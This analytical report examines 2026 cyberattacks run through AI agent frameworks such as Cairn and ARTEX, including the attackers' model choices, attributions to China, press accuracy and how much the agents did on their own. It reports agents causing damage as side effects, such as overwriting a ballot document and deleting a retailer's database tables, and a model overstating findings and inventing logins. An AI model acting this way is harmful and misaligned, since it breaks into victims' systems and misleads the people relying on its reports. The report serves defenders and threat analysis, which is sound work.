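This limits what we can learn about Cairn itself from the campaign, because some of the agents' success may have come from the skill pack. It also weakens Eyal Sela's argument that Cairn is hard to predict because it has no internal structure for cybersecurity. This copy had some structure of that kind, and agents that consult the same instructions in every attack may repeat themselves more.

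The attackers' copy also had a login page, which Zorz published a picture of. This operator therefore took at least one precaution that most of the other known operators had neglected, though a login page doesn't prove that the rest of the server was secure. Snorre expected state hackers to secure their dashboards, and the login page fits that, but a careful criminal could add one too.

### The three models

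Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the models refused the work.

GLM 5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, less than two months before the campaign's first possible attacks in August. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. CAISI found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

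Opus 4.6 is also the model that directed the attacks on online retailers. An attacker who relies on Anthropic's models can lose access if the company notices the misuse. By the summer, an attacker could get roughly the same hacking ability from a model that no company can take back. It isn't clear whether the attackers in Unit 42's report downloaded GLM 5.2 or paid a company to run it. Running a model this capable requires expensive hardware, so paying a company may well have been cheaper.

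The attackers appear to have compared models during the attacks. When they couldn't breach a target with Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two DeepSeek models, they tried again with Pro. This saves money by using the more expensive model only on harder targets.

It also means that the models' success rates in this campaign would be a poor measure of their ability. Pro got targets that Flash had already failed to breach, so it could have succeeded less often and still been the better model. A break-in by Pro after Flash failed wouldn't prove that Pro was better either, because Cairn's agents may take a different approach each time, and Flash might have succeeded if the attackers had run it again.

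### The standards body

Four cases show more clearly what the attackers achieved. At an industry standards body, where companies agree on technical specifications, they obtained dozens of working logins through password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account has enough failed logins to lock. In the university attacks, the agents had tried hundreds of passwords per person on average, without success.

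The attackers also overwrote a document in a live ballot on a standard. They could do this because the organization kept it in cloud storage that accepted changes without a login. Other flaws let them log in as any customer and control meeting and voting functions.

It isn't clear why the attackers changed the document. A spy who wants to keep reading an organization's files has little reason to alter one that its members are about to vote on. An agent may have overwritten it just to confirm that it could, making the damage a side effect, as when an agent deleted database tables at a bicycle retailer. But a company or government with this access could influence products for years by changing the text of a standard or voting in other members' names. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes reports that the attackers altered any votes.

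### The teachers' union

At a US teachers' union, a flaw in account creation let the attackers produce valid sessions. Websites use sessions to keep track of who has logged in, so someone with a valid session can use the site without entering a password.

In this case, Unit 42 carefully wrote that "the framework logged access to" more than one million member records, the largest number in the report, as well as about 31,000 entries in a contact database and the staff's password hashes. A hash is a scrambled version of a password. An attacker can't unscramble it directly, but can scramble millions of guesses and see whether any match.

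Jones (2026) wrote in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* that the hackers "exposed" more than a million records, but did not mention that the figure comes from Cairn's log, which records findings supplied by the agents. For example, an agent that opens a membership database and sees 50 names on page 1 of 20,000 could report access to a million records after reading only those 50.

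EconoTimes points out that the investigation did not establish that the attackers had copied every record they accessed. The union would still be wise to treat all the records as stolen unless its own logs show otherwise, because an agent that could open the first page could probably have downloaded the rest.

### The semiconductor company and the defense-policy program

The attackers got into a semiconductor company's live production system by guessing a password through brute force. They then created new administrator accounts and a persistent API token. An API token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. A persistent token works until someone cancels it, so the attackers could get back in even if the company changed all its passwords.

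EconoTimes says Unit 42 found the accounts and the token on the company's system, but for the union it cites Cairn's logs. If Unit 42 or the company saw the accounts on the system itself, this is the best-supported of the break-ins, because a new administrator account is hard to explain as an agent's mistake. But the wording may only reflect how EconoTimes summarized the report, and Unit 42 may have learned of the accounts from the same logs.

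In the fourth case, a registration endpoint (a web address that software uses to sign people up) exposed about 500 user records from a program connected with defense policy. Some included US military and government email addresses (.mil and .gov). The endpoint was open, so the attackers apparently didn't have to break in to get the records.

This is by far the smaller of the two collections of personal data, but it may be more useful for espionage, since most of the million teachers in the other would be of no interest to a spy. A list of 500 people interested in defense policy, some of them officials, would help a spy decide whom to approach or send a convincing fake email.

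Unit 42 didn't name the organizations, so outsiders can't ask them what happened. Some of the less fully described breaches in its count could be as minor as the one at SharkNinja's product support site.

### What people contributed

At the start of one task against a supplier of semiconductor equipment, the operator gave the agents the addresses of the company's VPN gateways, along with group names and shared group passwords for several of its sites. A VPN gateway lets employees connect to the company's network from outside, so an attacker with these details might be able to log in like an employee.

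Someone must have gathered this information before the task began. It could have come from an earlier break-in, a leaked document or another criminal. If the agents got into the supplier's network, their success would be due in large part to whoever obtained the passwords.

People also chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied other research and could step in during an operation, according to EconoTimes. The one-line goals therefore don't show all the human work in at least some of the operations, such as deciding which human rights groups to attack. This operator was probably more selective than the one behind NorForge's largest cluster. There were 25 operations here, while that cluster had more than 1,100 projects, and software seems to have picked many of its targets.

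### CL-STA-1238

Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that the campaign was "China-nexus intelligence collection" and named the activity CL-STA-1238. "CL" stands for a cluster of related activity that Unit 42 has not yet tied to a known group, and "STA" indicates a suspected state motive. Although the name includes "STA", the evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved.

Unit 42 based its judgment on the instructions in Chinese, the Chinese models and the choice of targets. The language and the models are weak evidence of espionage, because the thieves who attacked online shops also wrote in Chinese and used a DeepSeek model. People anywhere can use DeepSeek or GLM.

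The main reason to suspect a government rather than criminals is therefore the mix of targets, which includes human rights groups as well as chip suppliers and defense organizations. A criminal might break into a semiconductor company to sell its secrets or demand a ransom, but human rights groups usually have little money and few secrets worth selling. A government that regards such groups as opponents has a reason to read their files.

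The teachers' union is harder to explain this way. The operator may have targeted it for personal data, which both spies and criminals collect. VULONE's operator apparently attacked ministries for money, which is another reason not to infer too much about motive from targets. Moderate confidence in the espionage judgment seems about right.

Unit 42 also believes that one operator or a small team ran all the operations. The shared server and customized copy of Cairn are consistent with this, although several people in a larger organization could use the same server. Amazon relied on similar clues about language and targets in the university case, but those clues are too common to show whether the same operator was responsible.

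### More attacks with familiar methods

Unit 42 concluded that autonomous AI had raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. The weaknesses that the agents used were of well-known types. Besides weak passwords, exposed cloud interfaces and old published flaws, Zorz lists two that are common in websites:

- **Insecure direct object references:** A site lets a customer view invoice 1041, and the same customer can view a stranger's invoice by asking for 1042, because the site never checks whose it is.
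- **Mass assignment:** A site accepts more changes than it should. A form for updating a user's phone number might also accept a change to the user's role, so an ordinary member can become an administrator.

The evidence for greater volume is that a very small team attacked 19 organizations in two weeks. Unit 42's Andy Piazza told Jones that automation means attackers "can hit more targets faster". Zorz explains that an operator's working hours used to limit how many targets they could attack at once. However, nobody has measured how many organizations the same people could have attacked without AI. Attackers have also used ordinary programs for decades to attack thousands of computers at a time, so 19 isn't large in itself.

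The change in coverage may matter more. Ordinary scanning programs are good at detecting a known flaw in a widely used product, because the flaw looks the same everywhere. They are much worse at detecting that a particular union's website creates accounts incorrectly, or that a customer can see someone else's invoice. To find such flaws, an attacker has to understand what the site is for and who should be allowed to do what. Skilled people could always do that, but few would spend the time on a small organization's unusual website. Agents make it practical to examine such a site for two days.

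A rough calculation shows why this can be dangerous even if the attacks don't become more sophisticated. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a weakness that a competent attacker would find, and a team working by hand can examine 5 of them a month. If the team picks at random, each organization has a 0.5% chance of being examined in a given month, or about 6% over a year. If agents let the same team examine 50 a month, the yearly chance rises to about 46%.

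Unit 42 infers that the usual defenses still work, and recommends controlling logins better, exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching promptly. The inference holds for stolen or guessed passwords and for old flaws in common products. Patching helps less with a flaw in an organization's own website, because no outside company will send a fix. The union itself would have had to find the mistake in its account creation, or pay a penetration tester to look for it.

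On November 24, Unit 42 researchers described other campaigns in which AI agents automated break-ins across several kinds of systems. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) likewise found that the attackers used standard tools and that the agents left distinctive traces. This supports the conclusion about complexity, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same team. By then Amazon had also reported that Cairn's agents had found a zero-day, whereas exploiting the weaknesses on Unit 42's list had not required one.

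## November 20, 2026: who Amazon blamed, and how the report was received

Amazon published its report eight days after Unit 42's. It attributed the university attacks to a Chinese-nexus actor with moderate confidence, the same level Unit 42 had used, but did not name the operator. As The Hacker News noted, Amazon also did not establish that a government was behind the attacks. "Chinese-nexus" could therefore describe an intelligence officer, a private contractor or a criminal based in China.

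According to Bot Mutiny, Amazon cited prompts in Simplified Chinese, scripts with timestamps in China Standard Time, and the choice of universities "likely of strategic interest to China".

### The language of the prompts

People in mainland China and Singapore write simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong normally write traditional ones. The prompts therefore make it less likely that the operator came from Taiwan or Hong Kong, but a Chinese speaker in Singapore or Toronto could have written them.

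They would also have been easy to fake. Any translation program can turn an English sentence into simplified Chinese, and the goal the operator typed was only a few words long. In a longer text, an analyst might find slang or mistakes common in typing Chinese phonetically, such as a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. Those are harder to imitate, but the published accounts don't mention any.

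However, a deliberate false trail is unlikely, though not impossible. Amazon saw the prompts only because the panel was open, so the operator would have had to leave it open on purpose. Carelessness is a good explanation, since Snorre later found more than 20 other open panels that were probably malicious. Leaving the panel open on purpose would also have revealed a flaw that nobody had patched.

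### The time zone

China Standard Time is eight hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, as is local time in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Perth. Scripts that named the Chinese time zone would be slightly stronger evidence than scripts that only used the eight-hour difference, but the published accounts don't specify which these did. Anyone can change the setting in seconds, and someone who reuses another person's script can carry it over by accident.

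The hours an operator types are usually better evidence, because it is tiring to fake a working day for months. But this campaign lasted only 48 hours, and the agents worked through the night whether or not the operator was awake.

The time zone also adds less to the evidence from the language than it might seem to. Suppose 30% of the people attacking with Cairn are linked to China, and 90% of those write their prompts in Simplified Chinese, compared with 3% of the rest. An operator who writes in Simplified Chinese then has a 93% chance of being linked to China. Suppose also that, among these Simplified Chinese writers, 95% of those linked to China use China Standard Time, as do 60% of the others, because they live in Singapore or are faking both clues. With these invented numbers, learning the time zone raises the chance only from 93% to 95%.

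As in Unit 42's case, neither clue helps much to tell a spy from a thief.

### The choice of universities

Reed considers the targets the stronger evidence because language and clock settings are "easy to plant". To fake an interest in particular universities, an operator has to attack them. But NorForge put the average cost of a Cairn project in other campaigns at around $5, so an operator could cheaply add a few misleading targets.

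Coincidence is a more serious possibility. Universities attract many kinds of attackers because they have powerful computers and relatively open networks. The absence of mainland targets fits a Chinese government operation, but also a criminal in China who wants to avoid the local police.

As Reed points out, Amazon inferred that the universities were of strategic interest to China. Outsiders can't check that inference while the universities remain unnamed. An attack on four universities with large semiconductor laboratories would support it much more than an attack on four that happened to be next to each other on a list of addresses. The medical software isn't evidence of what the operator wanted either, because the agents came across it while looking for a way in.

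The clues make a link to China likely, and moderate confidence seems fair. They are much weaker evidence of state direction. Greig reported that Microsoft had linked Chinese state hackers to an attack on the software company ConnectWise that used ARTEX, a similar tool. That makes it more plausible that a state hacker would use Cairn, but it isn't evidence about this operator.

### Could it be an operator already known?

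CL-STA-1238, the activity that Unit 42 described, is an obvious candidate. It was under way in August and September, its operator also gave Cairn short goals, and many of its targets would interest a government. But that operator kept a customized copy of Cairn behind a login page, while the university operator's panel had no login. This is only weak evidence that they are different people, since someone with several servers can secure one and forget another. None of the coverage of Amazon's report connects the two operators.

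Amazon treated the operator who attacked online retailers as separate from the university campaign, according to Bot Mutiny, and Reed found no source linking the two. The dates are consistent with a connection, since the operator launched 105 Cairn projects starting on September 10, the day the known university campaign ended. But the operator had been attacking retailers since July, and nothing in Amazon's published findings suggests that the university attackers were interested in card data.

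The operator VULONE described is in some ways a closer match. From September 24, that operator used Cairn or something built on it against governments across Asia, and also left files open to the internet. VULONE thought the motive was financial. If the same person attacked the universities, the "strategic interest" might have been in selling access to them.

A shared server, a reused key for a language model, or long prompts with the same unusual wording would be better evidence of a match. Amazon published two IP addresses, so other companies can at least look for a shared server in their own records.

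### No public answer from Beijing

Bot Mutiny had seen no response from the Chinese authorities by November 21, and Reed had found no denial by November 25. We can infer little from this silence, because Amazon had not accused the Chinese government of anything. A denial would not have been much more informative, since China routinely rejects hacking accusations.

Greig and Bot Mutiny also quote no official from the universities' side. At least one government knew of the attacks, because it helped AWS notify the universities, but a reporter who doesn't know which country it was can't easily ask its ministries for comment.

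### How the press told the story

Trade publications covered the report first. Most repeated Amazon's findings accurately in the body of the article, but the headlines and summaries were less reliable. For example, *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* (Faisal, 2026) gives the right order of events, with root access in a later session, but according to its summary the agents gained root "in minutes". According to the summary of *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026), the agents acted "without human guidance".

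| Wording | Where it appeared | What Amazon reported |
|---|---|---|
| "Root Access in 11 Minutes" | IBTimes UK, headline | The agents could write files after 11 minutes and got root access in a later session |
| "Chinese AI Agents" | SecurityWeek, page title | The operator, not the agents, had a probable link to China |
| "without human guidance" | Paganini, summary | The operator chose the targets and the goal, but not each step |
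| "breach a second university" | Greig, article | Amazon inferred this breach and did not confirm it |
| "patched November 18" | Ferris, summary | Amazon gave no such date; the maintainers published their advisory that day and a fixed release on November 22 |

The first error probably spread because the two most striking facts, 11 minutes and root access, fit easily into one headline. Constantin says nothing false, but the summary puts both in one sentence, so a quick reader could easily conclude that the agents had taken over the server in 11 minutes.

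"Chinese AI Agents" is misleading for a different reason, because it could mean agents run by a Chinese person or agents that use a Chinese language model. The model used in the university attacks is still unnamed and could have been American.

Greig's headline described "Chinese hackers" discovering an "apparent zero-day". It hedged the wrong claim, because Amazon had high confidence in the zero-day and only moderate confidence in the link to China. The caution about the zero-day is understandable, since an AI agent finding an unknown flaw during an attack is a more surprising claim than a hacker being Chinese, but the less surprising claim can still have thin evidence.

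Reed also objects to "China-linked", which appeared in SecurityWeek's headline, because it sounds firmer than Amazon's moderate confidence. The objection is correct but a little hard on the reporters, since "China-linked" is a reasonable plain-English version of "Chinese-nexus" and Amazon used similar wording itself. The title of the Japanese version of its post, as quoted in TECH+'s *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), refers to a threat actor "linked to China" and doesn't mention confidence. "Chinese hackers" is a stronger claim because it gives the hackers a nationality, when Amazon reported only a probable link to China.

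General news outlets had the same problem, with less space to work in. IBTimes UK put "Chinese AI Hackers" in its headline and stated directly below that the attribution was made with moderate confidence. Readers who saw only the headline on social media or in search results would have missed that qualification.

The Japanese trade publication TECH+ put the 11 minutes in its headline and left out China. Its summary correctly states that the agents took control of the server after those 11 minutes, and it mentions AWS's advice that companies automate their response to attacks. The Indian news agency IANS retold SecurityWeek's article under a headline about "AI agents linked to China", but its text keeps the link at moderate confidence and calls the attacker unidentified.

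The chain from Amazon to SecurityWeek to IANS also shows how many news stories can rest on one source. By November 25, readers could find the 11-minute figure in search results in at least four languages, but the repetition added no support because every account took the figure from Amazon.

### What independent researchers thought

Reed, an information security engineer, gave the most detailed skeptical reading. Reed questioned how strong the clues to the operator's identity were and how other outlets had described them, but did not dispute that the attack had happened or that the agents had found the flaw. Reed marked these criticisms as opinion.

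Eyal Sela's remarks to Greig compared Cairn with ARTEX and did not address who attacked the universities.

Faisal expressed the broadest reservation, writing that Amazon's account "has not been independently confirmed". Outsiders have confirmed parts of the attack, but not the attack as a whole.

### How far to trust Amazon

Amazon's account depends on its own reading of a Cairn history that it has not released in full, so other researchers can't check whether Amazon left out an important prompt or misunderstood an agent's output. The panel was open to anyone, and another company might have saved a copy of the history, but none of the coverage mentions one.

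An honest analyst could also mistake a legitimate penetration test for an attack, since Snorre found signs of both on open panels. That mistake is unlikely here, because AWS arranged for the universities to be notified before it published and would probably have heard if they had hired the operator.

Amazon's security business also benefits when companies worry about fast, automated attacks. On December 3, less than two weeks after the report, *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) described AWS and the security company Miggo arguing at AWS's own conference that AI had left defenders only hours to respond, so companies should block attacks first and patch later. The university report is useful support for that argument. Its timing may have helped with publicity, though it also came only two days after the maintainers' advisory.

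But a company that wanted only to frighten customers could have left out the failed attacks and claimed more than moderate confidence about China.

Amazon's past work is also somewhat reassuring. AWS previously reported that an advanced attacker had exploited zero-days in Cisco and Citrix products. According to CyberScoop's *Amazon pins Cisco, Citrix zero-day attacks to APT group*, the two companies had already disclosed and patched the flaws, so there was no doubt that the flaws existed. The case shows that Amazon's analysts can recognize attacks on real flaws. It is weaker evidence of how often they identify the attacker correctly, since attackers rarely confess and outsiders seldom learn who was responsible.

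### What others confirmed

The strongest outside support for Amazon's report comes from MONAI Label's maintainers, who confirmed the flaw, according to The Hacker News. Anyone can also look for the flaw in the old source code. Amazon was therefore very likely right about how the server was vulnerable, but neither check can show that AI agents discovered the flaw or that anyone attacked a university.

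Zorz noted that other security companies had already documented attacks with Cairn. Those findings make it easier to believe Amazon's account of Cairn attacking a university from an unprotected server, though an agent finding a zero-day was unusual in November.

None of this supports the link to China. The universities' records could add the most evidence, but they would confirm the attack more easily than the attacker's identity, because the operator could have rented the servers behind both published IP addresses from anywhere.

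## How much the agents did on their own, and what was new

Amazon's title claimed that Cairn's agents had found a zero-day "on their own". In the text, Amazon claimed only that they had worked "without the operator choosing each next step". That would be true even if the operator had chosen every tenth step, so it helps to check who made each of the main decisions in the campaign.

### Who made each decision

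| Decision | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Operator | Supplied a list of IP addresses |
| Goal | Operator | Typed variations of "obtain shell access" |
| Methods | Agents | Amazon reports no instructions about what to try |
| Finding the flaw | Agents | Mapped the interface and chose which field to test |
| Writing files to the server | Agents | Followed directly from the test |
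| Gaining root access | Agents chose the technique | Unclear who decided to return to the server |
| Moving to the second network | Operator | Supplied the tunnel and told the agents to attack other machines |
| Stopping | Unknown | No published account says who ended the runs |

Zorz writes that the operator stepped in during only one session, which involved the tunnel. Amazon could read the operator's prompts, so it had a good chance of noticing if the operator had suggested methods in other sessions. Amazon worded its account carefully, but it probably didn't leave out a series of smaller interventions.

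Amazon's CJ Moses also made a stronger claim, that the agents "kept adapting for nearly a full day without human direction". The Register reported the remark and KBY Technologies repeated it. He seems to be referring to the two failed operations, which lasted about 16 hours and more than 6 hours. The failed operations are better evidence of independence than the successful attack, because an operator would hardly have had time in that attack's 11 minutes to read the agents' output and type a suggestion.

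The agents may have chosen some targets themselves, in addition to those on the operator's list. While attacking the GPU server, they also tried to log in to an administrators' dashboard, network storage, a VPN server and the campus portal. Some of these may have been on the list, but the agents could also have found them while exploring the network.

It is less clear who was responsible for the step from writing files to root access. The agents took it in a later session, using a flaw they had already found. If that session was a new project, someone had to tell the agents about the flaw, because agents on one Cairn project can't see another project's board. The operator would most likely have described it in the new project's starting point. In that case, the operator would have decided to go back to this server and build on the flaw, even if the agents worked out how. If the session continued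 the old project, the agents could have read about the flaw on the board and needed no help.

It is also unclear why the failed operations ended. The agents never got a shell through the Redis database. The operator may have given up after 16 hours, the agents may have run out of things to try, or the operator's account with a model company may have run out of credit. Knowing when to quit is a large part of a penetration tester's skill, and there is no evidence of whether the agents could judge this.

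Amazon's narrower claim is therefore well supported for finding the flaw and writing the first files, but "on their own" overstates how independently the agents worked across the whole campaign.

A percentage would not describe this division of labor well. If a taxi driver makes 40 turns to reach the address a passenger gave, the driver has made 40 of the 41 decisions, or 98%, but the passenger chose the destination.

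### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much of an attack an AI carried out, at 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

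The word "tactical" excludes choosing the targets, which people still did. They also had to approve the move from scanning a target to exploiting it, the use of stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and the choice of which data to take.

Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90% on the pace and volume of the requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. At the peak, Claude made several requests a second, which nobody could do by typing. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Measured by time, the person's share was between 1% and 14%. The percentage doesn't reflect that person's ability to call off the attack.

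The university operator seems to have given up this veto. Cairn's dispatcher assigns the next task without waiting for a person, and no account of Amazon's findings mentions an approval step between finding the MONAI Label flaw and exploiting it. In this respect, Cairn's agents had more freedom than Claude had a year earlier.

Anthropic also found that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, such as logins that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Cairn's agents may also have overstated or made up some of what they reported, but MONAI Label's maintainers confirmed the flaw itself.

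### The FortiGate break-ins of early 2026

People did much more of the work in the campaign described in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. The devices are firewalls that can also serve as VPN gateways, and their owners had left management pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices.

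The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write attack plans and programs. One program sorted through a victim's network and listed promising targets. At least once, the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked for a plan to reach more machines.

The attacker then had to carry out the plans. According to AWS, the commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network didn't match the plan's assumptions and largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

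Amazon's evidence included working files that the attacker had left on a public server, among them plans and notes on what had failed. Amazon also identified AI-written code by signs such as comments that only repeated the name of the function below them. This is good evidence that AI wrote much of the software, but weaker evidence of how the attacker divided the rest of the work, because the files don't record every action.

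By contrast, the Cairn agents in the university campaign both planned and acted, so they could use what they learned from a failed command in the next plan. They moved from Redis to other programs without a person having to work out why the attempt on Redis had failed. The newer campaign may also have used better models, so the improvement can't all be credited to Cairn.

### Google's AI-built exploit of May 2026

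On May 11, 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, such as a one-time code) in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

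The security newsletter Resilient Cyber wrote that Google was highly confident the criminals had used an AI model both to discover the flaw and to exploit it. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google did not believe the model was its own Gemini, but didn't identify which one it was.

That suggests Google had the finished exploit but not the conversation that produced it. A program can contain signs that an AI model wrote it, but it is much weaker evidence of who first thought to look for a flaw in the login. The criminals may have asked a model to search the whole tool, or they may have asked only about a function they already suspected. Amazon's evidence is better on this point because the Cairn history included the prompts.

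| Case | Date | What the AI did | What people did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Found and exploited flaws, sorted stolen data | Chose targets and approved major steps | Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude |
| FortiGate break-ins (AWS) | January 11 to February 18, 2026 | Wrote plans and programs | Carried out the attacks | Files on the attacker's open server |
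| Two-factor bypass (SiliconANGLE) | Reported May 11, 2026 | Helped find a zero-day and build an exploit | Planned a mass attack; other contributions unclear | Google's analysis |
| University attacks (Bot Mutiny) | From September 8, 2026, for about 48 hours | Chose methods, found a zero-day and exploited it | Chose targets and goal, supplied a tunnel | History on an exposed Cairn panel |

### What was a first

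Anthropic had reported in 2025 that AI found and exploited flaws in a live attack, so Cairn's agents were not the first to do so. Google had already reported a zero-day exploit built with AI, and criminals had been using Cairn in attacks since July.

The new element was the combination of finding a zero-day during an attack and using it to take over a real target, without a person telling the AI agents where to look. Of these four cases, only the university attacks come with a record of agents doing this. Anthropic did not describe any of the flaws in its case as a zero-day. The criminals in Google's case had one, but Google caught them before they could use it on a large scale, and nobody has published their prompts.

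The flaw also matters because it was in a product, MONAI Label, and so put every laboratory with an open server at risk. A mistake in one company's own website would have put only that company at risk. The operator could reuse the flaw without paying to run agents to find it again, and Amazon thinks this happened at the second university.

This was a first only among publicly documented attacks. Another operator whose panel was password-protected could have done the same thing months earlier without anyone finding out.

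Amazon concluded that "agentic offensive operations are already happening", in a statement quoted by Constantin. This is more modest than claiming that the attack was the first of its kind, and the earlier attacks on retailers had already made it clear.

### How hard the flaw was to find

A flaw is a "zero-day" if others don't yet know about it, however easy it is to find. Even an obvious flaw can be a new discovery if nobody has examined that code before.

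The flaw was easy to spot because there are standard ways to test for path traversal and the agents didn't need an account. To prevent such flaws, Reed recommends ordinary secure coding standards and a manual security review before release.

The three other flaws that the maintainers fixed in late November also suggest that few experts had examined MONAI Label closely.

Google's two-factor bypass was arguably harder to find than a path traversal flaw. To get around a login's second check, an attacker usually has to understand how the stages of the login fit together and notice a case the programmers overlooked. A tester can check a file name for path traversal without understanding much about the rest of the program.

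The step from the flaw to root access is the best evidence of skill in the attack, although planting a file that a program will load later is an established technique.

AI systems working for defenders could already do more than this. In May, Resilient Cyber described one that searches for flaws in stages:

1. Auditor agents scan for possible flaws.
2. Debater agents argue for and against the idea that an attacker could exploit each one.
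3. Other agents merge reports that describe the same flaw.
4. Prover agents try to construct an input that triggers it.

The last stage matters because it tests a suspected flaw instead of relying on a model's opinion. According to the newsletter, systems with several agents were increasingly outperforming single models, and organizations investing in them were finding real, critical flaws.

A system of this kind would probably have found the MONAI Label flaw if someone had run it on the program. So the attackers' advantage in September came less from better technology than from having a reason to examine whatever software the universities were running. The defenders with the best tools may never have heard of MONAI Label.

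### Volume or complexity?

Eight days before Amazon's report, Unit 42 had concluded that AI was increasing the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. Amazon had similarly written that the FortiGate attacker's advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

The university attack can be read as refuting that view. Attackers have usually needed either the expertise to find a zero-day or the money to buy one. Here the operator supplied only some addresses and a goal of a few words. If the operator could not have found and exploited the flaw alone, the agents added skill as well as speed.

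It can also be read as a confirmation. The agents used standard tests and found an old kind of mistake in a program with no login. They failed at everything harder, including a database without a password, and KBY Technologies stresses that they succeeded only against an application with a mistake in a single parameter. On this reading, the agents succeeded through coverage, by trying ordinary methods on many targets until one proved vulnerable, and the flaw was new only because nobody had looked for it.

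The second reading fits the known facts better, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each little-examined program has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a competent tester could find in an hour. A person who examines 10 of these programs has a 40% chance of finding at least one zero-day (1 − 0.95^10). Agents with the same skill that examine 100 have a more than 99% chance, and will find five on average. An ordinary attacker can therefore get a supply of zero-days, which used to be a mark of more capable attackers, just by examining more programs.

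One side also uses "complexity" to mean the difficulty of the technique, while the other uses it to mean what the operator could do to a victim who had installed every update. The technique was not very difficult, but the agents made a large difference to what the operator could do to such a victim.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and an experiment could settle part of it. Researchers could run the vulnerable version of MONAI Label on an isolated network and test it with ordinary scanning programs, novice testers, experts and agents using several models, all without advance information about the flaw. If the scanners or most of the novices found it quickly, the Cairn agents succeeded mainly because they looked, but if only the experts and the strongest models found it, the Cairn agents contributed real skill.

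The experiment would need many runs, because a single success could come even from an agent that finds the flaw in only 5% of attempts. If an agent found it in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be roughly 68% to 99%.

Amazon could help by publishing how many different programs on the operator's list the agents examined. Finding one easy flaw in 300 programs would support the view that the agents succeeded by checking many programs, while finding one in three programs would suggest that they were lucky or rather good. The operator's other prompts would help show how much technical skill the operator had. Someone who could write detailed technical instructions could perhaps have found the flaw without the agents, but a beginner almost certainly could not.

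Later attacks may provide better evidence than this one. The view that agents add only volume would be hard to defend if agents broke in through an unknown flaw in software that experts had examined for years, such as a major web browser, especially if they had to combine several flaws.

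## November and December 2026: official warnings and advice to defenders

Amazon published its report on the universities in the middle of about five weeks of warnings about AI attack frameworks. Google and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, published an early one, a guide for defenders called *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on October 30. The FBI issued the latest on December 5. Several of the warnings focused on ARTEX, a different tool from Cairn.

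### ARTEX and the FBI's first alert

ARTEX is an open-source framework that turns a goal in ordinary language into commands, which specialized AI agents carry out. Like Cairn, it has no language model of its own. According to the FBI's alert of November 13, a developer using the name Autumn-27 put ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, though Greig gives the month as August. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of the alert.

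The FBI reported that some attackers had gained privileged access, such as an administrator's rights, less than three hours after first targeting an organization. It gave no typical time, and warnings are most likely to mention the fastest attacks. Canadian officials also described incidents that took less than three hours, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The FBI and the Canadian officials may have been describing the same cases, since the FBI credits its figure to another source in a footnote.

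Attackers using ARTEX had stolen personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. After an attack on the software company ConnectWise, they also tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The alert coincided with outages at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but an FBI official saw no apparent connection, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

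By early November, researchers at the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles (control panels) open to the internet. Snorre had judged a little over 20 Cairn panels likely malicious. That count excluded demonstrations and legitimate testers, so the two figures don't measure how many attackers used ARTEX relative to Cairn.

### What Amazon's decoys recorded

Amazon published its findings on ARTEX the same day as the FBI's alert. Moses explained that from October 3 to November 5, Amazon's MadPot decoys received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory from real attacks. An agent sends its notes and instructions to a language model with each request, so the decoys may have posed as language-model services.

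Amazon found that several Chinese-nexus groups were stealing the keys that companies use to pay for AI models. They then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more. Another group attacked cryptocurrency exchanges, using live deepfake video to get past identity checks.

Most research on Cairn relies on data from servers that operators left open. Evidence from decoys partly makes up for this weakness, because decoys can also catch agents whose operators protect their consoles well. But decoys are also biased, since they catch only agents that are looking for whatever the decoys imitate.

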